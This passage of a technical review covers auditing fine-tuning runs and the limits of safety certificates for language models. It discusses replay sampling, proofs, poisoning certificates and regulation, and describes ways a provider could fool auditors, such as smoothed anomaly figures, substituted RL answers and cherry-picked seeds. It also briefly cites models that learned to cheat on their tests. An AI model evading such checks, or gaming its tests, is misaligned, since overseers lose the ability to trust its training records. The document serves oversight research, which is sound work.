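A hash shows that nobody changed a record after it was sealed, but not that the record was accurate when sealed. In one test, Xia and colleagues altered Adam's first moments in a copy of an accurate record and recalculated all the hashes to match, but the replay still exposed the change.

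In a fuller test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps with three planted faults: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. Ten steps were chosen at random for checking. The verifier accepted the first seven, then rejected step 35 because the recorded update size was zero and the replay produced 0.085. By then it had repeated 34 steps in about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. The verifier stopped at the first fault it found, but separate checks of steps 19 and 51 caught the other two.

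The tested version was simpler than the full design. It drew its random numbers locally instead of from a public source that neither party controls, and it didn't check that each batch came from the agreed dataset.

### How many steps to check

An altered step doesn't make the later steps look wrong, because the provider can compute them correctly from the altered state. The auditor has to replay the altered step itself. If k of N steps are altered and the auditor draws s different steps at random, the probability of drawing at least one altered step is

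$$P=1-\frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible draws that contain no altered step. The table applies the formula to a run of 200 steps.

| Altered steps | Chance that 10 checks include one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 41 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 21 |

These figures understate the chance of catching a fault, because the auditor also replays the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step. For one pattern of five skipped updates, Xia and colleagues calculated that ten random checks would have a 55% chance of replaying at least one skipped update, compared with a 22.8% chance of choosing one directly.

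Random checks are good at catching widespread cheating but poor at catching a single altered step. If 29 steps (1%) were altered in a stage of 2,905 steps, like DPO in the OLMo 2 recipe, about 220 checks would give a 90% chance of directly hitting at least one of them. With a checkpoint every five steps, each check repeats about four steps on average, so the auditor would repeat about 880 steps, or 30% of the stage. If only one step were altered, a 90% chance of finding it would require about 2,600 checks.

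### Guiding the checks

Xia and colleagues tried to find altered steps faster by ranking steps by how unusual their loss changes and update sizes were. They drew about 80% of the checks from the top 15% of the ranking and the rest from the remaining steps.

In one run of 100 steps on Qwen2.5-1.5B, they quadrupled the learning rate at ten steps, and five of these landed among the 15 most unusual. Six checks were then enough, five from the top 15 and one from the remaining 95. The probability of missing every altered step is

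$$\frac{\binom{10}{5}}{\binom{15}{5}}\times\frac{85}{95}\approx0.084\times0.895\approx0.075$$

so the six checks hit one 92.5% of the time. Unguided sampling needs 20 checks to pass 90%. The next table compares the two approaches, each with enough checks for at least a 90% chance of a direct hit.

| Alteration | Altered steps in the top 15% | Unguided checks | Guided checks | Change in audit time |
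|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 updates skipped | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Using guidance to find the skipped updates wasted time because none of them ranked as unusual. In longer runs on the 7-billion-weight model, the top 15% of the ranking contained 9 of the 15 steps with a raised learning rate but only 1 of the 15 skipped updates. Skipped updates have a size of zero, but they may not have stood out because ordinary updates also shrink as the learning rate falls.

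The savings are also a best case, because Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks knowing where the altered steps were, information a real auditor wouldn't have, and measured the audit times on a single honest run. The provider also writes the figures used for the ranking, so it could make altered steps look ordinary. When the researchers smoothed those figures in one example, guided sampling needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for unguided sampling. Unguided sampling is therefore safer against a provider who may be trying to deceive the auditor.

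Exact replay also slows the provider's training. On the 7-billion-weight model, the whole system increased training time by 13 to 50%, depending on text length. Almost all of this came from deterministic kernels, while the hashes and checkpoints added less than 1%. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 replayed steps matched to the last bit. The auditor needs the same GPU type and software as the provider, unless both use arithmetic that is reproducible across hardware, as in OPEN-1B.

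### Checks during training

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move most of the verification work to the trainer. A supervising program runs on the trainer's machine, records every update and replays a random sample during training. An outsider then needs little computation to check the resulting certificate.

Hashing billions of weights after every update would be slow, so the program first multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of directions and hashes the much smaller result. Liu and Sharma call this a behavioural fingerprint, but the program computes it from the weights, not the model's answers.

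It is hard to change a model while preserving its fingerprint. For example, if the weights are (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the fingerprint is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Changing either weight alone changes the fingerprint, so a cheater has to change both to keep it at 2.6, for example to (3.8, 0.4). In a large matrix with many directions, a hidden change has to spread over many weights. Liu and Sharma trained a model with 100 million weights to change its outputs while keeping its fingerprint, and they still detected every meaningful change.

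For a model with 2.02 billion weights trained on two GPUs, the system replayed 1% of the updates and increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It almost always detected undeclared training data in amounts that earlier research suggests are enough to poison a model.

These tests used pretraining, which has far more updates than fine-tuning. If the program replays each update with probability p, it has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of replaying at least one of k altered updates. At p = 1%, that chance is about 10% for 10 altered updates and reaches 90% at 230, which is 8% of the updates in the DPO stage above. A fine-tuning audit would therefore need a higher replay rate.

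The certificate can establish that the run used a declared example or, if the verifier also has the training data, that it left one out. The trainer can keep the training method private. But the replays run on a machine the trainer controls, and the practical version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a deliberately obscured part of the supervising program. Liu and Sharma describe a cryptographic alternative that doesn't need this assumption, but they chose the obscured program because it is faster.

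### Proofs that keep the training data private

Providers may be unwilling to show an auditor their data or weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets them prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. Such proofs have long been too slow to produce for training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million weights.

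*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports much faster proofs for LoRA. For each step, the provider proves that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the gradients follow from the declared loss, and that the weights and both moments changed as AdamW's formula requires. The provider then combines the proofs for all steps into one file of about 4 MB, which an auditor can check in under 0.2 seconds.

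Proving a step took 16.8 seconds for LoRA matrices of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, so a LoRA run of 2,905 steps would need 14 to 25 hours of proving. Xia and colleagues quote 122 to 249 seconds per step for *VeriLoRA* (2025), another system of this kind, so proving the same run would take four to eight days.

The figures from Akgül and colleagues need independent confirmation. They don't name their base model or give its size, and size largely determines how long a proof should take. They also list the wrong authors for a paper they build on. Their method replaces ordinary arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove, which raised perplexity by 2 to 3%. The proof allows small errors within declared limits, so the method still relies on a tolerance, and they acknowledge that loose limits weaken the guarantee.

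Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove every training step by instead proving how well the finished model scores on a text, although their system's name stands for a proof of training. The provider first commits to the model's weights. The auditor then chooses the text, and the provider proves the model's loss on it without revealing the weights. Because the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the provider can't tune the model to it.

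For 512 tokens, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds on models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds at 13 billion. These times are sums of separate measurements of the model's components, not timings of complete proofs. An auditor could choose harmful requests paired with refusals and learn the probability the model assigns to those refusals. That is useful evidence about a private model, but it doesn't show what the model would write on its own or how it was trained.

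The next table compares the methods.

| Method | What it establishes | What the auditor must see | Main cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay (Srivastava and colleagues) | Every checkpoint follows from the declared training | Data, settings, weights and rounding log | The auditor repeats the whole run | 117 million weights |
| Sampled replay (Xia and colleagues) | The checked steps match the sealed record | Base model, plus complete states and batches for the checked steps | 13 to 50% slower training at 7 billion weights, plus the replays | 7 billion for an audit, 14 billion for exact replay |
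| Certificate written during training (Liu and Sharma) | The run probably had no undeclared updates | Initial training state and final model; the data too, to confirm that an example was left out | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 2.02 billion |
| Proof of every step (Akgül and colleagues) | Every step follows the declared recipe, within set error limits | Settings, hashes and the proof | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Not stated |
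| Proof of a score (Liang and colleagues) | The committed model has the stated loss on the auditor's text | Architecture, score and proof | 41 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens | 13 billion, from component timings |

For a customer who is allowed to see the data and the training state, sampled replay has the best evidence of working on models large enough to be useful. When the data must stay private, proofs of every training step would give a stronger guarantee, but there is less evidence that they work on large models.

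### What a passed audit leaves open

None of these methods can verify that the agreed data were good. A provider who faithfully trains on badly written refusals will pass, and Xia and colleagues explicitly treat harmful data that was part of the agreement as out of scope. Akgül and colleagues can prove limits on how many examples of each kind, including refusals, a run used. However, their tests enforced maximums, and a customer buying safety training would want a minimum. The proof also relies on the examples' labels, so it can't show that an example labelled as a refusal contains a good one.

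An audit of one training run doesn't cover runs the provider discarded, so a provider who trained with many seeds and kept only the best run would still pass.

The record also starts from a given base model, whose hash identifies the weights but not the training that produced them. That gap matters because the pretraining run strongly affects which jailbreaks work after safety training. A customer who receives the final weights can compare their hash with the sealed one, but someone who uses the model over the internet can't. Liang and colleagues point out that a service could secretly run a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Detecting that requires a separate proof for the answers themselves.

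A training run can be executed correctly and still produce an unsafe model, so the auditor still has to test whether the model refuses harmful requests. Liang and colleagues warn that even their proof of a score is not a general guarantee of safety.

### What reinforcement learning adds to the record

Reinforcement learning needs a longer record than supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Xia and colleagues define a training step as a calculation that turns the previous state and a batch into the next state. In supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the provider can commit to the batches in advance. Akgül and colleagues sketch how to extend their proofs to DPO. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its answers during the run, so nobody can commit to them beforehand.

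The provider could treat the answers and rewards as ordinary data and record them at each step. The auditor could then check that the update follows from them, but not that the model wrote those answers or that the agreed scoring rule produced those rewards. A provider could insert answers written by another model and still pass. To rule this out, the auditor would also have to repeat the generation and scoring, which requires more information:

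| Addition to the record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Version of the weights in the sampler | The sampler may be some updates behind the trainer |
| Sampling settings and random-number state | They determine which tokens the model picks |
| Sampler's kernels, batch sizes and number of GPUs | Rounding can change a token and everything after it |
| Every generated answer, including discarded ones | Otherwise the provider could keep only convenient answers |
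| Scoring program or reward model, with its scores | The rewards determine which answers training makes more likely |
| Reference model | It sets the penalty for drifting |
| Results returned by tools | The model's next words depend on them |

If exact generation takes too many resources, an auditor could calculate how likely the recorded weights were to produce each recorded answer. Text from another source would often be improbable under those weights. But the auditor would have to set a threshold, and a careful cheater could use text that meets it, much as a cheater can stay within the tolerance in proof-of-learning.

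An auditor may be unable to repeat some parts of a training run. If the rewards came from another company's model, that company may have changed or withdrawn it by the time of the audit. If the model searched the web during training, the pages may have changed. The auditor would then have to accept the recorded scores and pages as given, unless the outside service signed each result when sending it.

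## What can a safety certificate for a fine-tuned model cover?

An audit can establish that a training run took place as recorded, but not that the resulting model is safe. A safety certificate is a signed statement that a model meets a given requirement. It could make any of four claims, which are easy to confuse because a developer may cite the same refusal tests for all of them.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can break it |
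|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint: this checkpoint passed these tests | A hash of the weights, fixed test conditions, and prompts the developer hasn't trained or selected on | Noise in the answers and the judge; different rounding, number format or software when the model is in use |
| Recipe: this recipe usually yields models that pass | Many independent runs, all of them reported | Seeds, data order, the base model, and settings missing from the written recipe |
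| Run: this run happened as stated | A sealed record that an auditor can replay, or a proof | Missing moments, counters or random-number state; hardware that rounds differently |
| Further training: this model will stay safe if someone trains it more | Test runs of further training, or an enforced limit on how the weights can change | The new data, the scaling of the weights, the optimizer's moments, traces of earlier stages |

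None of these claims implies another. For example, a model may pass every test even though its recipe usually fails. The word "reproducible" can describe either the recipe claim or the run claim. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) defines reproducibility as getting the same or sufficiently similar results when repeating the same or a sufficiently similar experiment. Getting the same weights from the same seed supports the run claim, while getting similar refusal rates from new seeds supports the recipe claim.

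### How many runs have to pass?

Suppose that a recipe yields a failing model with probability p each time a developer uses it. The chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they do all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all passing | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
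|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three passing runs are therefore compatible with a recipe that fails more often than it works. If one run fails, a developer needs 93 runs instead of 59 to support a 5% upper bound on the failure rate. Even a recipe with a true failure rate of 1% has a 45% chance of producing at least one failure in 59 runs.

A developer needs fewer runs if they use each run's score instead of only counting passes. If the rate of harmful answers is normally distributed across runs, ten runs are enough to say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future runs will score below the average plus 2.91 standard deviations. Chang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.1 points between fine-tuning seeds, which would put this limit 6.1 points above the average. If the ten runs averaged 10%, the limit would be about 16%.

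This shortcut depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, which ten runs are too few to show. It would fail for training like Jose and Stastny's, in which the model learned to cheat on the tests in some runs and never did in others.

### What counts as an independent run?

A developer who fine-tunes one base model with 59 different seeds has still sampled only one pretraining run, so the 5% bound applies only to further fine-tuning runs from that base model.

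As an extreme example, suppose that 20% of pretraining runs produce base models that always fail after fine-tuning, and the rest produce base models that always pass. A developer who fine-tunes a single base model 59 times has an 80% chance of seeing 59 passes and wrongly concluding that the recipe fails less than 5% of the time. If each fine-tuning run used a newly pretrained base model, the chance of 59 passes would be about two in a million.

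Real base models don't differ this sharply, but a new pretraining run changed which jailbreaks worked far more than a new fine-tuning seed did. Based on the compute Chang and colleagues reported for models with a billion weights, 59 fine-tuning runs would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, and 59 runs that each start with new pretraining would take about 46,000. A developer who will only ever fine-tune one base model can reasonably skip the new pretraining if the certificate names that base model.

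Runs can share other faults, such as a data order that doesn't vary with the seed or a judge that is too lenient. The developer also has to settle on the recipe before the first run that counts. Suppose three runs fail, the developer gives refusals more weight in the loss, and the next ten runs pass. Those ten runs are evidence about the new recipe, but only if the developer would have reported them had they failed.

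### Choosing the best of several seeds

If a recipe produces a passing model 20% of the time, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one. If the developer reports only the successful run, neither a reader nor an auditor who replays that run can distinguish this recipe from one that always works.

Picking the highest score causes two separate errors. A measured score combines the model's true score with noise from the test. Let σ_run be the standard deviation of the true scores across seeds, σ_test that of the noise, and e_K the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. If both are normally distributed, the best of K measured scores exceeds the recipe's average by about

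$$e_K\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2+\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}$$

and only a share σ²_run/(σ²_run + σ²_test) of that lead is real. With 20 seeds, e_K is 1.87. If σ_run is 3 percentage points and σ_test is 1.5, the chosen model's measured refusal rate will be about 6.3 points above the recipe's average. About 5.0 points of this are a real advantage, and 1.3 are luck in the test.

Testing the chosen model on fresh prompts removes the 1.3 points that were due to luck. This corrects the claim about the checkpoint, and users benefit from the remaining 5.0 points. But the fresh test doesn't show that the recipe's average is 5.0 points lower. To support a claim about the average, the developer has to disclose the results of all 20 runs.

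Disclosure relies on the developer's honesty, since discarded runs leave no trace in the chosen one. A certifier could reduce this reliance by asking the developer to commit to a recipe before the certifier draws the seeds at random. The developer could still try other seeds in private, but couldn't submit the resulting models for certification.

### Testing further training

Two models can give identical answers and still respond differently to the same training, so tests of a model's current behaviour cannot support a claim about how it will respond to future training. To support such a claim, the certifier has to train copies of the model.

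Such a certificate would declare a set of further training runs, including the data, method, learning rates, number of steps and starting optimizer moments, and set a limit on harmful answers after each run. For example, a certifier could take two harmless datasets, use both LoRA and full fine-tuning at three learning rates, and repeat each combination with five seeds. If all 60 runs pass, the average failure rate over the declared combinations is below 5% with 95% confidence. But each combination has only five runs, so at the same confidence level its own failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

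The result wouldn't apply to other datasets or higher learning rates, and certainly not to deliberate training on harmful answers. A developer could also prepare a model specifically to pass the declared runs, so the certifier should keep some of the datasets secret until the developer has submitted the weights.

A formal guarantee can cover every dataset if it limits where the weights may go. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call an update method M safe if, for every possible dataset D′,

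$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta+M(\theta,D'),x,y)\big]\le\delta$$

Here θ stands for the current weights, φ measures a fault such as the error rate on the original task, and δ is the highest acceptable value of φ. The method computes a box around θ in which φ never exceeds δ. After any training, it moves weights that have left the box back to the nearest edge.

Suppose a tiny model scores a harmful request as w₁ + 2w₂ and refuses if the score is at least 1. With weights (0.5, 0.4), the score is 1.3. If each weight can move by at most r, the lowest possible score is 1.3 − 3r, so when r = 0.1 the model refuses at every point in the box of allowed weights. If fine-tuning proposes (0.7, 0.1), the score would fall to 0.9 and the model would no longer refuse. Clipping both weights to the box gives (0.6, 0.3) and a score of 1.2, so the model still refuses.

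The seed, the data order and the optimizer's moments can't break this guarantee, because it holds wherever training ends inside the box. But a useful box is hard to find for a large network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues pass upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer, which takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. These limits are looser in deeper and wider networks, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change.

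The language experiments therefore trained only a single linear layer, which classified hate speech or sentiment from the fixed outputs of existing language models. The method certified useful minimum accuracies on the original task while the layer learned new datasets. This is still far from certifying the refusals that a whole language model writes. Because the test sample is finite, the measured error must also be below the limit by a margin, which is about 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 independent examples at 95% confidence. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning and reports that the guarantees also loosen as networks get deeper.

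Someone also has to enforce the box. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could do this by clipping every update, but anyone who downloads the weights can skip the clipping.

### Certificates against altered preference data

A different kind of formal guarantee concerns the safety data. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, calculate how many training examples an attacker would have to alter to change a model's answer. They split a set of preference pairs into 20 parts, train a separate model on each part with DPO, and have the 20 models vote on every token of an answer.

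Each altered example affects only one part, so in the worst case it controls one model's vote. Let V₁ be the number of votes for the winning token and V₂ the number for the runner-up. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so k alterations can't change the result if

$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1$$

If 15 models vote to begin an answer with "Sorry", four vote for "Sure" and one votes for something else, the gap between the top two is 11 and the certificate covers five altered examples. With 20 models, a certificate can cover at most nine altered examples, even when all the votes are the same.

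Often it matters only that an answer doesn't become harmful. Suppose that eight models vote for "I", seven for "Sorry", five for "As" and none for "Sure". One altered example could change the first word from "I" to "Sorry", which does no harm. But an attacker would have to change six votes for "Sure" to win outright. Ghitu and Wicker's main contribution is a way to calculate how many votes must change before a harmful first word wins. The table gives the share of test prompts for which they could certify the first token.

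| Model | Can't change, 1 altered example | Can't change, 9 altered | Can't become the harmful token, 5 altered | Can't become the harmful token, 9 altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 98.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 95.6% | 38.6% |

A run-off between the top two tokens raised the second column of results to between 42% and 62%. Ghitu and Wicker also report that over 90% of prompts stay safe against nine alterations when an attacker must use one altered dataset against many prompts at once. However, their formula for this contradicts their explanation of which votes an attacker can change, so the figures in the table are safer to rely on.

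More models give stronger certificates. In a test where models chose software tools, Ghitu and Wicker used supervised fine-tuning to train 500 small adapters on 100 examples each. For the typical request, an attacker would need to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to induce a different valid tool call. But producing an answer with all 500 adapters took 150 seconds on one GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

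The certificates cover the vote of the whole group, so they don't apply to a single model released on its own. They also don't cover jailbreaks, other prompt attacks, or backdoors that respond to a trigger. And they don't show that the group was safe to begin with, since it may already have learned to give harmful answers from the original data.

Hidden influences on training can also weaken the guarantee. The calculation assumes that a model's vote stays the same if the attacker didn't change its training data. But retraining that model with another seed or different rounding could change its vote. The published training settings don't list a seed, and the models generated tokens partly at random. A strict guarantee would require deterministic training and fixed random draws during voting.

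Voting also helped against attacks far larger than the certificates cover. When Ghitu and Wicker altered about 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen topic or company, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% against the voting group. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) instead modifies DPO to withstand a limited number of reversed preference labels. According to the paper, earlier robust methods for fixed preference data handled random errors but not deliberate attacks.

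### What rules and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, which it defines mainly by their use. A fine-tuned language model falls under these rules only if it is part of such a system. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

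The European Commission's *Annex IV* covers the development steps, any pre-trained systems used, the training methods and data, and the computing resources. It also covers test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Providers have to describe any planned changes and how the system will continue to comply after them. The documentation includes the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider declares that the system meets the Act's requirements.

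Annex IV doesn't mention seeds, repeated training runs, optimizer moments or the rest of the training state. A provider could arguably include them under "methods and steps", but the list doesn't require it. The documentation therefore centres on the checkpoint claim, and describes the recipe without evidence of how reliably it works.

US medical-device guidance deals with retraining more directly. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can describe planned changes to an AI-enabled device when it first applies for authorization. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application for each one. The guidance is not legally binding.

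The FDA explained what such a plan should contain in its December 2024 text, which preceded the current version of August 2025. The manufacturer states what will trigger retraining and which parts of the model will change, including settings and optimization methods. It keeps test data away from the developers and explains how it will avoid bias if it uses the same test data repeatedly. It sets acceptance criteria in advance. If a change fails them and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to an unrelated cause, it records the failure and doesn't make the change.

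In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, but its ability to detect real emergencies has to stay within a set margin. A similar plan for a language model could allow retraining to reduce mistaken refusals, provided the rate of harmful answers on secret prompts rises by no more than one percentage point.

Under this approach, nobody has to predict the outcome of retraining, because the manufacturer tests each new version before releasing it. It therefore works only when the party that retrains the model also follows the plan. The December 2024 text's questions about retraining don't mention seeds, the number of runs or the optimizer's moments. A manufacturer that retrained with 20 seeds and submitted the best result would have to explain how it avoided overusing the test data, but those questions don't require it to report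 how many runs it discarded.

Aviation regulators separate the training process from its result. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2021), set out a W-shaped development process in a report with the company Daedalean. It has separate steps for managing the learning process, training the model, verifying the learning process and verifying the finished model. The outline doesn't specify how many training runs are needed. EASA refined its guidance in March 2024, and a research project it started is looking for practical ways to meet its requirements for the learning process.

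Binding aviation rules are still in development. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply them to particular areas of aviation. The standards body EUROCAE is also drafting a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, which it aims to finish by December 31, 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other aircraft software.

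### Is the released checkpoint enough?

The case for certifying only the released checkpoint is that it is the model people will use. A tester can examine it directly, and a safe model is still safe if the developer needed twenty attempts to produce it. Requiring 59 runs would multiply the training needed, favour companies with the most computing power and slow urgent safety fixes. The evidence would also go out of date quickly, because developers change their data and methods between releases.

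The strongest reason to look further is that the recipe affects how much a passed test means. Suppose that a test passes 95% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones. If 90% of the models from a recipe are safe, a model that passes is safe with probability

$$\frac{0.9\times0.95}{0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05}\approx99.4\%$$

If only 10% are safe, the same calculation gives 68%. Two models with the same test result can therefore deserve different levels of trust, even if nobody ever retrains them. Further tests on new prompts would narrow the difference, unless a flaw in the test lets the same unsafe models pass every time.

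How much more a certificate should cover depends on how people will use the model. If one company runs the model and never lets customers train it, testing every new checkpoint may be enough. If a company sells the same safety training to many customers, each customer needs evidence about the training recipe. An open-weight release needs at least some test runs of further training, because others will fine-tune the model and the developer can't test the results.

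Even a certificate limited to the checkpoint should state how many runs the developer tried, how it chose among them and whether the final test used fresh prompts. The developer already has this information, so disclosing it requires no extra training.
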